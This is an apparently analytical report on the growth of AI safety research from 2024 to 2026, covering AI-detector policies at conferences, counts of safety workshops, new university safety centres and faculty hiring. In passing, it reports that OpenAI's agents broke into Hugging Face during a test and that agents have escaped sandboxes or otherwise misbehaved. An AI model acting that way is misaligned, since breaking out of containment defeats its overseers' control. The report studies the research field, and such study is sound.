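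In 2026 ICLR acted against a paper only when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, because AI-text detectors can flag innocent authors. The chairs of the NeurIPS position track instead relied on detector scores when they desk-rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total. They rejected 77 on the score alone and the other 101 on the score plus other evidence, such as an author's declaration that no AI was used. For another 123 papers, they asked for a version history to prove that people had written the substance.

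arXiv's rule is about unchecked output. Authors who leave clear evidence of it, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks, face a one-year suspension. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that many of them must afterwards submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before the restriction ends. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, described a stricter version to 404 Media, with peer review required for later submissions and no stated end. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can police it at scale.

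These rules will also distort future counts. Submissions to ICLR 2027 could fall because of the one-paper limit, even if interest has not declined.

### How much of the growth AI could explain

The workshop gives the widest range of estimates for how much growth came from AI tools. Submissions rose by 481 between the last two editions. If AI tools were responsible only for the 59 papers that the chairs desk-rejected, they account for 12% of the rise. The high estimate assumes that, without AI tools, submissions would have kept growing at the monthly rate of the previous 17 months. The 2026 edition would then have received about 446 papers, which leaves 355, or 74% of the rise, above trend. Some of that excess must reflect real interest in interpretability. The true figure lies somewhere between 12% and 74%, but the data don't show where.

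Economics offers a crude way to estimate how much AI writing tools have added to the growth in AI preprints. Economists also have these tools, but AI is not their main subject, and growth in their arXiv preprints sped up by five percentage points a year. The same boost would account for about an eighth of the recent growth in AI preprints. That share is likely too low, because AI researchers probably adopted agents sooner and use them more.

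Far fewer accepted conference papers appear to be AI-written. Pangram, which sells the detector, found that 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions were more than half AI-generated. According to NeurIPS, the detector classed only 1% of the accepted papers as AI-generated. If ICLR's safety share was close to the pooled 8.3%, removing that 1% would leave a share of about 7.4% even if all of those papers were about safety, still above the 6.1% of 2025. AI-written papers therefore cannot account for most of the gain since 2025, at least at ICLR, though agents may have helped with research that people then wrote up.

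However, ICLR 2026 closed to submissions in September 2025, before most of the jump that the NeurIPS chairs measured the following spring. The detector's results for accepted papers do not cover ICML 2026, which supplies part of the tracker's latest figure, or NeurIPS 2026. If the share of safety papers at NeurIPS 2026 rises sharply, someone will need to run the same check before attributing the rise to greater interest in the field.

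## Which workshops, tracks and conferences are new?

Safety workshops were already multiplying before reasoning models appeared. NeurIPS accepted three for 2023 and seven for 2024, and it chose all seven before OpenAI released o1‑preview. It accepted ten for 2026, but its workshop programme had nearly doubled since 2024, so safety's share fell slightly. The clearest new arrival is Agents in the Wild, a workshop on the safety and security of agents. It ran at ICLR and ICML in 2026 and will run again at NeurIPS in December.

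### From a one-year workshop to a conference

A workshop is the easiest way for a topic to enter a conference, but its place is also the easiest to lose. Organisers submit a proposal, and the conference's workshop chairs approve it for one meeting, with no guarantee for the next. NeurIPS gives each workshop a room and audiovisual equipment but does not pay for speakers' travel. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou et al., 2023) lists relying too heavily on a series' past success among the common faults in proposals. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) explains that the chairs sometimes had to choose between readmitting a group and giving its topic to new organisers, and that they decided case by case.

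The next step is a subject area, which authors choose from a list when they submit a paper to the main conference. No one has to apply to run it again. To drop it, the conference would have to find another heading for the papers researchers will keep submitting and for the reviewers who know the subject.

A special track goes further because it has its own call for papers and often its own chairs and rules. The NeurIPS position paper track, for example, set its own policy on AI-written text. Closing a track is a public decision that removes a route to publication people have planned around.

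The last step is for a subject to get its own conference with published proceedings. No host conference can then drop it or give its place to another topic. The new conference can still fail if submissions or sponsors disappear, but its papers stay in the record and on their authors' CVs.

Even a first workshop usually follows a good deal of research. When the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was accepted at ICML, one of its organisers called it the first academic workshop on the subject and a "lagging indicator" of the subject's legitimacy, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024). A new workshop is therefore better evidence of interest a year or two earlier than of interest at the time it meets.

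### Safety workshops by year

Titles are the simplest basis for a count. Under the rule used here, a workshop is about safety if its title names at least one of these subjects:

- safety or safeguards
- the alignment of AI with people
- interpretability or explainability
- attacks on AI models, or security against attack and misuse

The rule leaves out fairness, privacy, reliability and governance. A wider version also includes titles about trustworthy or responsible AI. The table shows the counts under both versions for seven official lists, along with the number of titles that name AI agents.

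| Conference | Proposals | Accepted workshops | Safety | Safety share | Safety, wider rule | Agents in title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 51 | 26 | 1 | 4% | 4 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 3 | 5% | 4 | 2 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 7 | 13% | 10 | 2 |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 4 | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | – | 63 | 5 | 8% | 7 | 4 |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 4 | 9% | 8 | 8 |
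| NeurIPS 2026 | 477 | 102 | 10 | 10% | 14 | 23 |

*Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023* (Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) lists only one workshop with a safety title, which was about backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. Three other workshops had "trustworthy" in their titles, which was still the usual word for this kind of work before ChatGPT affected the conferences.

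The vocabulary of workshop titles had changed by the end of 2024. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists Safe Generative AI, Red Teaming GenAI, Pluralistic Alignment (aligning AI with people who hold different values) and Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents.

ICML 2024 also had at least three safety workshops, including Mechanistic Interpretability. The organisers of another, Next Generation of AI Safety, asked how to build strong safeguards for future systems (ICML, 2024). A third dealt with the questionable assumptions that alignment methods make about human feedback. These workshops are not in the table because they come from only part of that year's programme.

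Some titles are hard to classify. The count includes a workshop on safe robots and another on the explainability and security of medical models, though neither has much to do with loss of control. It also includes the Lock‑LLM workshop at NeurIPS 2025, which is about preventing people from copying or retraining models without permission. It leaves out "Failure Modes in Agentic AI" and "Technical AI Governance Research", both at ICML 2026, and "Who Verifies the Agents?" at NeurIPS 2026. Adding those three would raise the ICML share to 14% and the NeurIPS 2026 share to 11%.

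A search for "alignment" can also pick up papers on "representational alignment", the study of how far artificial and biological systems represent the world in similar ways, and so mistake growth in that subject for growth in AI safety. Representational alignment has its own workshop at ICLR. According to ICLR's programme, the workshop's organisers counted 303 submissions on the subject to the main conference in 2024, 443 in 2025 and 688 in 2026.

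### Which workshops could be a response

Organisers write workshop proposals about six months before the workshop meets, so the proposal dates matter more than the meeting dates.

| Conference | Proposals due | Decisions | Example of a safety workshop | Could it respond to reasoning models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 31 May 2023 | 5 July 2023 | Multi-Agent Security | No |
| ICML 2024 | Early 2024 (estimate) | 27 March 2024 | Mechanistic Interpretability | No |
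| NeurIPS 2024 | Summer 2024 (estimate) | By 2 August 2024 | Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | No |
| ICLR 2025 | Autumn 2024 (estimate) | By 3 February 2025 | Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment | Barely |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 30 May 2025 | 4 July 2025 | Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI | Yes |
| ICLR 2026 | 10 October 2025 | 1 December 2025 | Agents in the Wild | Yes |
| ICML 2026 | Early 2026 (estimate) | Spring 2026 (estimate) | Compositional Learning: Safety, Interpretability, and Agents | Yes |
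| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 June 2026 | 11 July 2026 | Interpreting Agent Behavior | Yes |

The firm dates for the 2023 and 2024 workshops come from the calls and announcements of NeurIPS (2023), ICML for 2024, and NeurIPS (2024), whose August newsletter links to the list of 2 August. The dates for ICLR 2025 come from its announcement, and those for NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2026 come from the conferences' timetables.

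NeurIPS published its 2024 list nearly six weeks before o1‑preview came out, so neither a reasoning model nor the agents of 2025 can explain the largest share in the count. The Safe Generative AI organisers instead cited a belief among many researchers that advanced AI could endanger society, and named generative models as the main force behind the previous two years of progress (NeurIPS, 2024). That reads as a response to ChatGPT and the systems that followed it.

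The same list shows that workshops had "agents" and "reasoning" in their titles before the best-known agent and reasoning products existed. Besides the workshop on safe agents, it includes Open-World Agents and System‑2 Reasoning at Scale ("System 2" is psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought). A workshop on mathematical reasoning was in its third edition in 2023.

NeurIPS 2025 was the first of these meetings whose organisers had ample time to react to reasoning models, since proposals were due more than eight months after o1‑preview and four months after R1. Most of the reaction came from people working on capabilities. The First Workshop on Efficient Reasoning, for example, aimed to make such models cheaper to train and run, and its description in the NeurIPS programme cites o1 and R1 as the progress that prompted it. Another workshop covered the foundations of reasoning in language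 models.

The number of safety workshops at NeurIPS fell from seven to five, and none of the five had agents or reasoning in its title. One of the five was at the smaller meeting in Mexico City, where NeurIPS ran eight of its 63 workshops.

No safety-related title on any of the seven lists mentions reasoning or chains of thought. If many researchers had wanted a separate community for monitoring what models write as they reason, they would probably have organised at least one workshop on it by late 2026. However, workshops without safety in their titles can also cover it. The 2025 workshop on multi-turn conversations, for example, listed the "loss of alignment" in current models among its research questions. Papers on the safety of reasoning models could also go to general workshops on language models, as one early study of R1 did at ICML.

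The spread of agents led to new workshops. Agents in the Wild was held at ICLR 2026, and ICML and NeurIPS accepted it within the same year. Proposals for the ICLR workshop were due in October 2025, after a summer in which coding and computer-use agents came into wide use. NeurIPS will also hold the first workshop on interpreting the behaviour of agents. Another ICLR workshop covered agents that keep learning throughout their use, with long-term alignment to human values as one of its themes, and a third covered AI that improves itself.

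Some existing workshops added agents or safety to their titles. The workshop on compositional learning (learning to combine known parts in new ways) was subtitled "Perspectives, Methods, and Paths Forward" at NeurIPS 2024 and "Safety, Interpretability, and Agents" in its second edition, at ICML 2026. Workshops on deep learning for code, which went back to at least 2023, turned to coding agents in late 2025. This fits the pattern expected under steady continuation, in which established meetings take up the new systems, though some organisers may have relabelled their workshops to use popular terms.

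Workshop proposals for NeurIPS 2026 closed more than a month before the agent break-ins of July 2026, so ICLR 2027 is the first of the three conferences where researchers could propose workshops in response.

### Safety workshops and all workshops

An alternative explanation is that conferences are holding more workshops on every subject. *Workshops at ICLR 2025* (Sui, Alquier and colleagues, 2025) reports that ICLR doubled its accepted workshops from 20 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 by running them over two days, while proposals rose only from 103 to 122. NeurIPS is spreading its 2026 workshops over three cities. This expansion would produce more safety workshops even if interest in safety had not grown.

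At NeurIPS, growth in the total number of workshops explains much of the rise in safety workshops since 2024, but little of the rise before then. Ten of the 102 workshops in 2026 are on safety. There would be about five if safety had kept its 2023 share and about 13 if it had kept its 2024 share, so safety workshops have grown more slowly than the programme since reasoning models arrived.

Pooling the lists gives much the same result. The three lists chosen before o1‑preview contain 11 safety workshops out of 140, or 7.9%, and the four later ones contain 21 out of 249, or 8.4%. Under the wider rule the shares are 12.9% and 13.3%. If ICLR 2025 is counted in the earlier group, because its organisers had little time to react, the shares under the narrow rule become 7.2% and 9.1%. The counts are small and come from different mixes of conferences, and a single workshop changed the NeurIPS 2024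 share by almost two percentage points, so these figures could miss a modest speed-up.

Workshops with agents in their titles, by contrast, became more common, rising from 4 of 140 before o1‑preview to 36 of 249 afterwards. Of those 36, 23 are at NeurIPS 2026. Only four of the 36 also count as safety workshops, and two of those are editions of Agents in the Wild. Researchers reacted strongly to agents, but mostly by organising workshops on building, testing and using them.

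However, the lists include only the workshops that chairs accepted, not all those that researchers proposed, and chairs limit the number on popular topics. Salim and colleagues turned down strong proposals on language models in 2024 to keep a balance between research areas. Neu and Paquette received at least 60 proposals with some form of "agentic AI" in the title, about a quarter of the 247 they considered, and accepted only a handful. Main-track papers are judged on merit, with no limit per topic. This could be why safety's share of papers kept rising after 2024 while its share of workshops levelled off.

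The number of proposals would therefore be a better measure of interest. Between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 167 to 477 at NeurIPS and, according to ICLR (2026), from 51 to 151 at ICLR. None of the three conferences has said how many of these were about safety, though publishing the titles of rejected proposals would make a count possible. Even then, the growth might partly reflect people submitting more proposals each, since NeurIPS decided in 2026 that nobody could appear on more than two.

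Few safety workshops return to NeurIPS regularly. None of the seven from 2024 returned in 2025 under the same name, whereas 11 of the other 49 did, including long-running workshops on climate change, optimisation and the physical sciences. None of the five safety workshops from 2025 is on the 2026 list either. Some moved to other conferences. Pluralistic Alignment reappeared at ICML 2026, and Mechanistic Interpretability went from ICML to NeurIPS and back, and received 801 submissions for its latest edition. Others may have continued under new titles. A community that has to find a new host every year is still at an early stage of becoming established, even if it attracts many papers.

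### Safety as a subject area

ICML now has a separate subject heading for safety. In the Hugging Face list of papers accepted in 2026, "safety" appears under "social aspects", just as "large language models" appears under "deep learning". This groups safety with AI's effects on society, although much of the research is about the internal workings of models.

ICML first listed safety in its call for papers for the 2025 meeting, after the jump in safety papers and too early for R1 to have influenced the decision. The organisers might have been responding to o1‑preview, but conferences usually add a subject area once they have enough papers for it, so new subject areas lag behind research.

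### Meetings outside the big conferences

Safety researchers also hold meetings that don't need a conference's approval. *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024) describes one, part of a series, held on 21 July 2024 around ICML. People from industry, universities and government discussed interpretability, robustness, governance and the evaluation of models. Five days later, the Next Generation of AI Safety workshop met in the same city. An independent series can choose its own subjects and guests, but it adds less to a young academic's CV than a conference with reviewed proceedings.

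Roytburg and Miller include SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, in their collection of papers from 2020 to 2025. They group it with FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society as venues specific to ethics and safety. A new conference needs organisers, money and a location before it can call for papers. SaTML had published proceedings by 2025, so its planning almost certainly began before September 2024, too early to be a response to reasoning models.

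It is harder to tell whether the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) was a response to reasoning models. It existed by 2025, when Roytburg and Miller addressed a study to its community, which they describe as working where safety, ethics and alignment meet. But it could just as easily have begun with the alarm over ChatGPT in 2023. Its mixed membership also suggests it was not a reaction to one kind of system. Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics researchers to share venues and research programmes to bridge a divide that predates chatbots.

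## Which university centres for AI safety have opened since 2024?

Only two new centres with university links clearly work on AI safety in the narrow sense, one in Norway and one in New York State, and both date from early 2026. Planning for the Norwegian centre began in the first half of 2024, before o1‑preview came out, and the New York centre grew out of a state programme launched in spring 2024. Most other new centres deal with responsible AI, ethics or AI in general. The clearest reaction to agents came in autumn 2026, when funders and directors turned existing institutions towards work on agents. Nobody keeps a register of such centres, so the evidence is a list of dated cases that certainly misses some.

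### The centres that came before

The oldest centre, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, closed on 16 April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its researchers helped to start the study of AI alignment and AI governance. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is the institute's own side of a dispute with its host. The institute lost its staff just after ChatGPT had made its subject famous, because it depended on a department that could stop it from hiring.

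Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI studies how to build systems whose goals match human values. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded its launch with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, dated 29 August 2016 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). The foundation argued that donors who succeed in building a new field very often fund academic centres, and hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure a place for safety work within machine learning. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who leads the centre, expected to spend up to $2 million in the first year and eventually about $7 million a year. But the foundation estimated a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

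Stanford's Center for AI Safety opened in 2018, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, a secondary source. An early, undated leaflet from the centre describes a team of four professors and their research groups, with an emphasis on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified). By February 2026, the centre's *Executive Overview* (2026) listed three co-directors, at least 16 affiliated professors, eight postdoctoral and visiting scholars and more than 30 graduate students. "Foundation model safety", the safety of large general-purpose models, had become one of its five research areas.

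That is substantial growth, and a count of new centres would not include it. But the overview is a brochure for companies, which can join for $50,000 to $300,000 a year, and the affiliates are professors with posts in other departments. Some affiliates' work is only loosely connected to safety in the narrow sense. One, for example, studies misinformation on digital platforms.

Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) followed in 2022. Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI* reports that Underwriters Laboratories, best known for testing product safety, committed $7 million over three years. That period ended in 2025. CASMI's website was still online in mid-2026 and named UL Research Institutes as its sponsor, but the site may have stayed up after the funding ended.

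The openings that followed ChatGPT also began before reasoning models. Cambridge launched its Institute for Technology and Humanity in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release and in the same month as the first international summit on AI safety (ITV News, *University of Cambridge launches AI research centre to ensure technology benefits humanity*, 2023). The institute brings historians and philosophers together with computer scientists and robotics experts, so it belongs to the wider category of responsible AI.

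### Which new centres count

A centre counts here if it has a name and people in charge, its founders announced it in 2024 or later, and it is run by a university or by a research institute that works closely with universities. Its main stated purpose must be to make AI systems safe or secure against misuse, misalignment or loss of control. Centres that mainly study fairness, the effects of AI on society or the use of AI in other subjects do not count, even if their announcements mention safety.

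The table includes near misses to show how much the last condition affects which centres qualify. Dates, funders and purposes come mainly from the institutions' own announcements.

| Centre | Announced | Founder and money | Main purpose | Narrow safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for AI Security and Safety, Norway | February 2026 | Simula; no budget given | Research on attacks, misuse and unintended harm | Yes |
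| New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, Binghamton | January 2026 | $30 million from donors, $25 million from the State University of New York | Research on the safety, security and transparency of AI models | Yes |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, Cape Town | October 2025 | University of Cape Town and Global Centre on AI Governance | Bringing African priorities into debates on AI safety | Partly |
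| Centre for AI Safety, Newcastle | No date given | At least £200,000 from Lenovo for a joint laboratory | Safe autonomous decisions in hospitals, vehicles, factories and energy | Partly |
| Center for Explainable, Ethical, and Trustworthy AI, Cincinnati | September 2025 | Nearly $500,000 from a federal agency, $165,000 from its college | Ethics and humanities research | No |
| National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society (CAISA), Denmark | April 2025 | 50 million kroner from the Danish state over three years | Responsible use and governance of AI | No |

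A centre's name is a poor guide to the kind of safety it studies. Newcastle University's *The Centre for AI Safety* presents the centre as a response to the rapid advance of AI, but its examples are critical systems such as autonomous vehicles. Researchers were studying the safety of such systems long before ChatGPT. Of the centre's seven planned strands of work, two (ethical AI and sustainable development) belong in the wider category, and another is applying for grants. The centre also shares its initials with the Center for AI Safety, an unrelated non-profit in San Francisco, so it is easy to confuse them when searching.

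The Cape Town hub has safety in its name and works mainly on policy. It launched on 2 October 2025, according to the UCT AI Initiative, the university's AI programme. In IT-Online's report of the launch, the programme's interim director, Jonathan Shock, said the hub aims to get Africa's priorities represented while building research capacity and influencing policy. Policy research on loss of control would count as safety in the narrow sense, but the hub also covers peace, security and social impact.

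Denmark's centre is a clearer case. The University of Copenhagen's *New national centre to strengthen responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2025) says the centre will study how a democratic society should develop and govern AI. Copenhagen leads it with Aalborg University, and researchers from three other Danish universities take part. The centre has 50 million kroner in funding, roughly $7 million, which is about what Northwestern received for its three-year centre.

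At Cincinnati, the philosophy department runs the new centre. The University of Cincinnati's *Humanities focused AI center launches at UC* (2025) reports that its director, Andre Curtis-Trudel, told local broadcasters it would study the ethics of AI rather than the technology. Its federal money comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (University of Cincinnati, 2025). A centre like this can do useful work on misinformation and cybercrime, but counting it as an AI safety centre would make the field look much larger than it is.

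### How Simula's centre came about

The best evidence of when planning began comes from Simula, which announced in February 2026 that it was establishing the centre after nearly two years of preparation. That puts the start in about spring 2024, after ChatGPT but before o1‑preview, which came out only 17 months before the announcement.

The decision to go ahead could still have been a response to later systems. Simula credits three developments in 2025 with adding momentum:

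- the award of a national research centre for sustainable, risk-averse and ethical AI
- funding for a network on trustworthy AI and security with two Norwegian universities, NTNU and OsloMet
- the launch of an open-source tool for checking the safety of AI systems

None of the three developments has an obvious link to reasoning models or agents, and Simula mentioned neither in its announcement. It gave Simpleaudit, a framework for auditing AI safety, as an example of the results to expect from the centre. Michael Riegler, who heads the safety half of the centre, spoke of risks that already exist and others that will emerge as more people adopt AI. Simula gave no budget or number of staff, and hopes to expand with public and private partners. It put two of its own professors in charge, which fits the pattern Jappe and Heinze call layering, where an institution adds a new field to its existing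 ones.

### New York's centre, launched twice

Governor Hochul's office announced the Binghamton centre on 21 January 2026 in *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). A group led by Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda gave $30 million, and the State University of New York added $25 million in capital funding. The $55 million total is about ten times Berkeley's launch grant. The governor's office called it the first independent AI research centre at any American public university, but Berkeley is also a public university, so the claim depends on how one defines "independent".

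The centre's roots go back to spring 2024. *Empire AI Consortium to Make NYS a Global Leader in AI*, a state announcement carried by EIN Presswire, describes Empire AI as a shared computing centre for New York's universities and lists Secunda among the backers. In it, the state argued that leaving researchers without enough computing power had enormous implications for AI safety. Secunda's support for academic AI computing, the state's interest and the safety argument all predate o1‑preview. The January announcement does not say when Secunda and the university began talks, so they may still have conceived the new centre in 2025.

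The January announcement mentions neither reasoning models nor agents, though Secunda wanted research that could explain how advanced models behave in real use. In November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul presented the centre again, this time as an independent tester of AI systems. In CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, one of the centre's leaders, said that it could study how to "prevent agents from escaping their sandboxes", which are closed environments for running software safely. His remark looks like a direct response to events such as the one four months earlier, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

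Politics also played a part in the launch. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) reports that Hochul blamed federal inaction, and links the launch to the RAISE Act, a New York law that from January 2027 will require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. That law alone might have been reason for the state to want expert testers.

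It is unclear how much testing the centre can do. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* says the centre can study only what companies make public, which excludes unreleased models. The July break-ins happened during companies' own tests, so the centre might have had no chance to spot the danger beforehand.

The number of staff is also uncertain. More than 80 scientists from across New York will contribute, but Binghamton has not necessarily hired them. In mid-2026, Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* still listed recruiting faculty and researchers among its aims. Ten months after the university promised an immediate search for leaders, the centre had two interim directors, Morrisett and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University.

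### Preparation can take months or years

A centre can be set up in less than the two years Simula took. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority early in 2016, then began concrete talks about a Berkeley centre and announced the grant that August. The process took less than eight months, helped by a willing funder and a famous professor whose work the foundation had already discussed supporting. Northwestern had worked with Underwriters Laboratories since 2020, one to two years before CASMI opened.

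| Centre | First known step | Announcement | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Early 2016 | August 2016 | Under eight months |
| Northwestern | 2020 | Early 2022 | One to two years |
| Simula | About spring 2024 | February 2026 | Nearly two years |
| Binghamton | Spring 2024, through Empire AI | January 2026 | About 20 months |

If it were set up as quickly as Berkeley's, a centre planned in response to o1‑preview could have opened by summer 2025, rather than in autumn 2026 as Simula's experience suggests. No centre in the list did so. This is only slight evidence against a burst of new centres, because centres probably rarely open that quickly, and most of those prompted by reasoning models would still be in preparation.

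The launch announcements from Simula, Binghamton and Copenhagen do not mention reasoning models or agents, and neither does Newcastle's description of its centre. These texts are weaker evidence than dates, because universities write them for donors, ministers and the public, and a centre could easily work on agents without mentioning them.

### New money for agents at existing institutions

The British government announced two AI laboratories in June 2026, one led by Oxford and the other by University College London, according to Eastern Eye's *UK launches two AI research labs with £60m backing*. They will share up to £60 million over six years to develop AI that is cheaper, more reliable and easier to use. Both are general AI laboratories, so neither belongs in the table.

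That autumn, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years for work on the safety and security of agents. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* names both laboratories among the recipients and notes that scrutiny had grown after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed misbehaviour by their agents. The pledge came within months of those disclosures, much sooner than anyone could have founded a centre. However, it provides computer time from a company that sells the chips, and does not by itself pay for researchers.

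Canada has funded projects instead of a new centre. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported in February that four Canadian researchers had won grants through an international alignment programme led by Britain's AI Security Institute. CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the programme in Canada, lists a University of Toronto project on safety guarantees for advanced AI. The project's description connects it to settings where several agents work together. Such projects can start in existing laboratories as soon as they are funded.

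The United States may soon have a larger initiative called AI Forge, a university-led forum that DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026 (Griffin, 2026, *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, a company blog post). It would cover interpretability, control and resistance to attack, which fit the narrow definition better than the aims of most centres in the table. When Griffin wrote, the agencies were still asking universities for information, so AI Forge was still a plan.

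Gifts for AI in general are much larger than any for safety. Los Angeles Times' *A historic $200-million USC gift from Nvidia board member* (2026) describes a surge of donations above $100 million. The University of Southern California will use its $200 million to recruit researchers in medicine, film and other fields. Observer's *The Tech Billionaires Funding A.I.’s Next Chapter on Campus* (2026) reports a $100 million gift for a new college at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Binghamton's $55 million is less than a fifth of those two gifts combined. Some of the money for general AI could pay for safety research, but the donors did not give it for that purpose.

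New general AI institutes can include safety without making it their main subject. TechCentral.ie's *AI engineers and researchers to advance discovery across humanities and the sciences* describes University College Dublin's new AI institute, whose main job is to help researchers in every subject use AI. Its director, Robin Burke, also wants it to examine AI's limitations and effects critically. Counting only centres with "safety" in their names would miss any safety research there.

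### Missing, renamed and empty centres

The list is only weak evidence that centres are opening faster. Oxford, Berkeley, Stanford and Northwestern opened four centres in the 19 years to the end of 2023, while Simula and Binghamton announced two in early 2026 alone. But the older four are the famous ones, and smaller centres from those years could have closed without leaving a record. Recent announcements are much easier to find. With only two recent cases, one more centre in 2024 or 2025 would also change the pattern.

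The list has no centre in China, Japan or Singapore. Some may have opened there, because the list comes mostly from English-language announcements. ETO ranked Tsinghua University fifth in the world for safety articles under its broad definition, so China at least has enough researchers to staff one. The list may also miss safety groups at American and British universities that use names such as "trustworthy AI" or belong to larger institutes.

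Renaming can inflate the count of new centres. Someone who treated both the January and November launches as new would count Binghamton's centre twice. A computing school renamed after a large gift could look like a new institution even though its professors and students are the same.

The announcement of a centre is also little guide to how many people work there. University Post's *New AI centre launches at University of Copenhagen* describes Denmark's national centre at its launch as having a couple of desks and a few office chairs in a former reception area. Its ten chief researchers already worked at Danish universities. That is a normal way to begin, and the centre may have filled up since. But counting it in 2025 would record a plan, because any additional researchers would arrive later.

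A better count would start from a fixed list of universities, such as the 100 that publish most at the main AI conferences, and check each one every year for a safety centre. It would record how many people each centre pays, excluding affiliates, and when its funding ends. Archived university websites would let someone extend the count back to 2018. Without such a count, nobody can say whether centres opened at a faster rate after 2024 than before.

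## Are universities hiring safety faculty and teaching safety courses?

Several American universities taught AI safety courses in autumn 2025, including Harvard's first, and a few advertised professorships in neighbouring subjects such as AI security. The main surveys of computer science departments have no category for safety, so it is unclear whether safety hiring is growing. Computer science departments advertised about a third fewer tenure-track posts (those that can lead to a permanent professorship) overall for 2026 than for 2024. By one estimate, the number of people doing technical work at organisations that specialise in AI safety rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, but that count leaves out most professors and doctoral students.

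### Headcounts of the field

According to a September 2025 headcount, the field had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, with about 600 in technical safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same compiler's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, respectively.

For the technical figure, the compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated from their websites how many people worked on safety. The list has 70 entries, each with a founding year. Exponential curves fitted to it show growth of 24% a year in organisations and 21% a year in staff.

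The staff curve may understate growth because the list gives only one staff figure per organisation. For example, the curve seems to count Anthropic's 2025 safety team from 2021, when the company was founded. Counted this way, the groups that existed in 2022 had about 400 staff, a third more than the compiler's estimate of about 300 at the time. Staff reached 620 in 2025, which is growth of about 15% a year from 400, or about 27% a year from 300.

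Founding years avoid that problem. Excluding one organisation that appears twice, the list has 9 organisations founded in 2021, 14 in 2022, 10 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 5 in 2025, though the compiler said the 2025 figure covered only part of the year. The counts show no sign of a burst after reasoning models appeared. One of the five founded in 2025, Geodesic, works on monitoring chains of thought, so it is plausibly a response to reasoning models.

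Sixteen of the active entries on this list are university research groups, centres or student teams. Together they have about 130 people, a fifth of the total. Only one of them, a group at George Washington University, began after 2022. A commenter who works on technical safety in academia objected that many researchers there study safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and the compiler agreed that the list measures the staff of safety organisations. It appears to miss many people, since about five in six safety papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026 had no detected link to a specialised organisation or funder.

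The governance figures are even less certain. The count rose from 100 to about 500 people partly because the list is longer and now includes 50 staff at the European AI Office. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge wrote that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on the relevant risks.

Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lets researchers label their profiles by subject. The compiler counted 45 profiles labelled "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. This count includes professors and doctoral students outside the safety organisations. But anyone can add a label without changing what they study, and two counts three years apart cannot show whether the rise came after ChatGPT or after reasoning models.

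### Computer science hiring

Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, has classified adverts for tenure-track posts by subject for ten years. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) covered 423 institutions, nearly all of them American, that were hiring for 2024. If an advert for one post names four subjects, Wills counts a quarter of a post for each. He then groups the subjects into 16 areas.

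Wills's area for AI includes large language models, generative AI, responsible AI, and AI ethics, fairness and explainability. AI safety and alignment do not appear in any of the 16 areas, so any post for an alignment researcher advertised in autumn 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, must have gone under another label.

The 2026 figures come from a weaker source, a job-board article titled *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*. But they match an analysis of that season's adverts, which found that advertised posts had fallen by a third since 2024.

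| | Posts starting in 2024 | Posts starting in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions advertising | 423 | 311 |
| Tenure-track posts | 879 | 588 |
| Share in AI | 21% | 29% |
| Posts in AI (estimate) | 185 | 171 |
| Share in security | 18% | 21% |
| Posts in security (estimate) | 158 | 123 |

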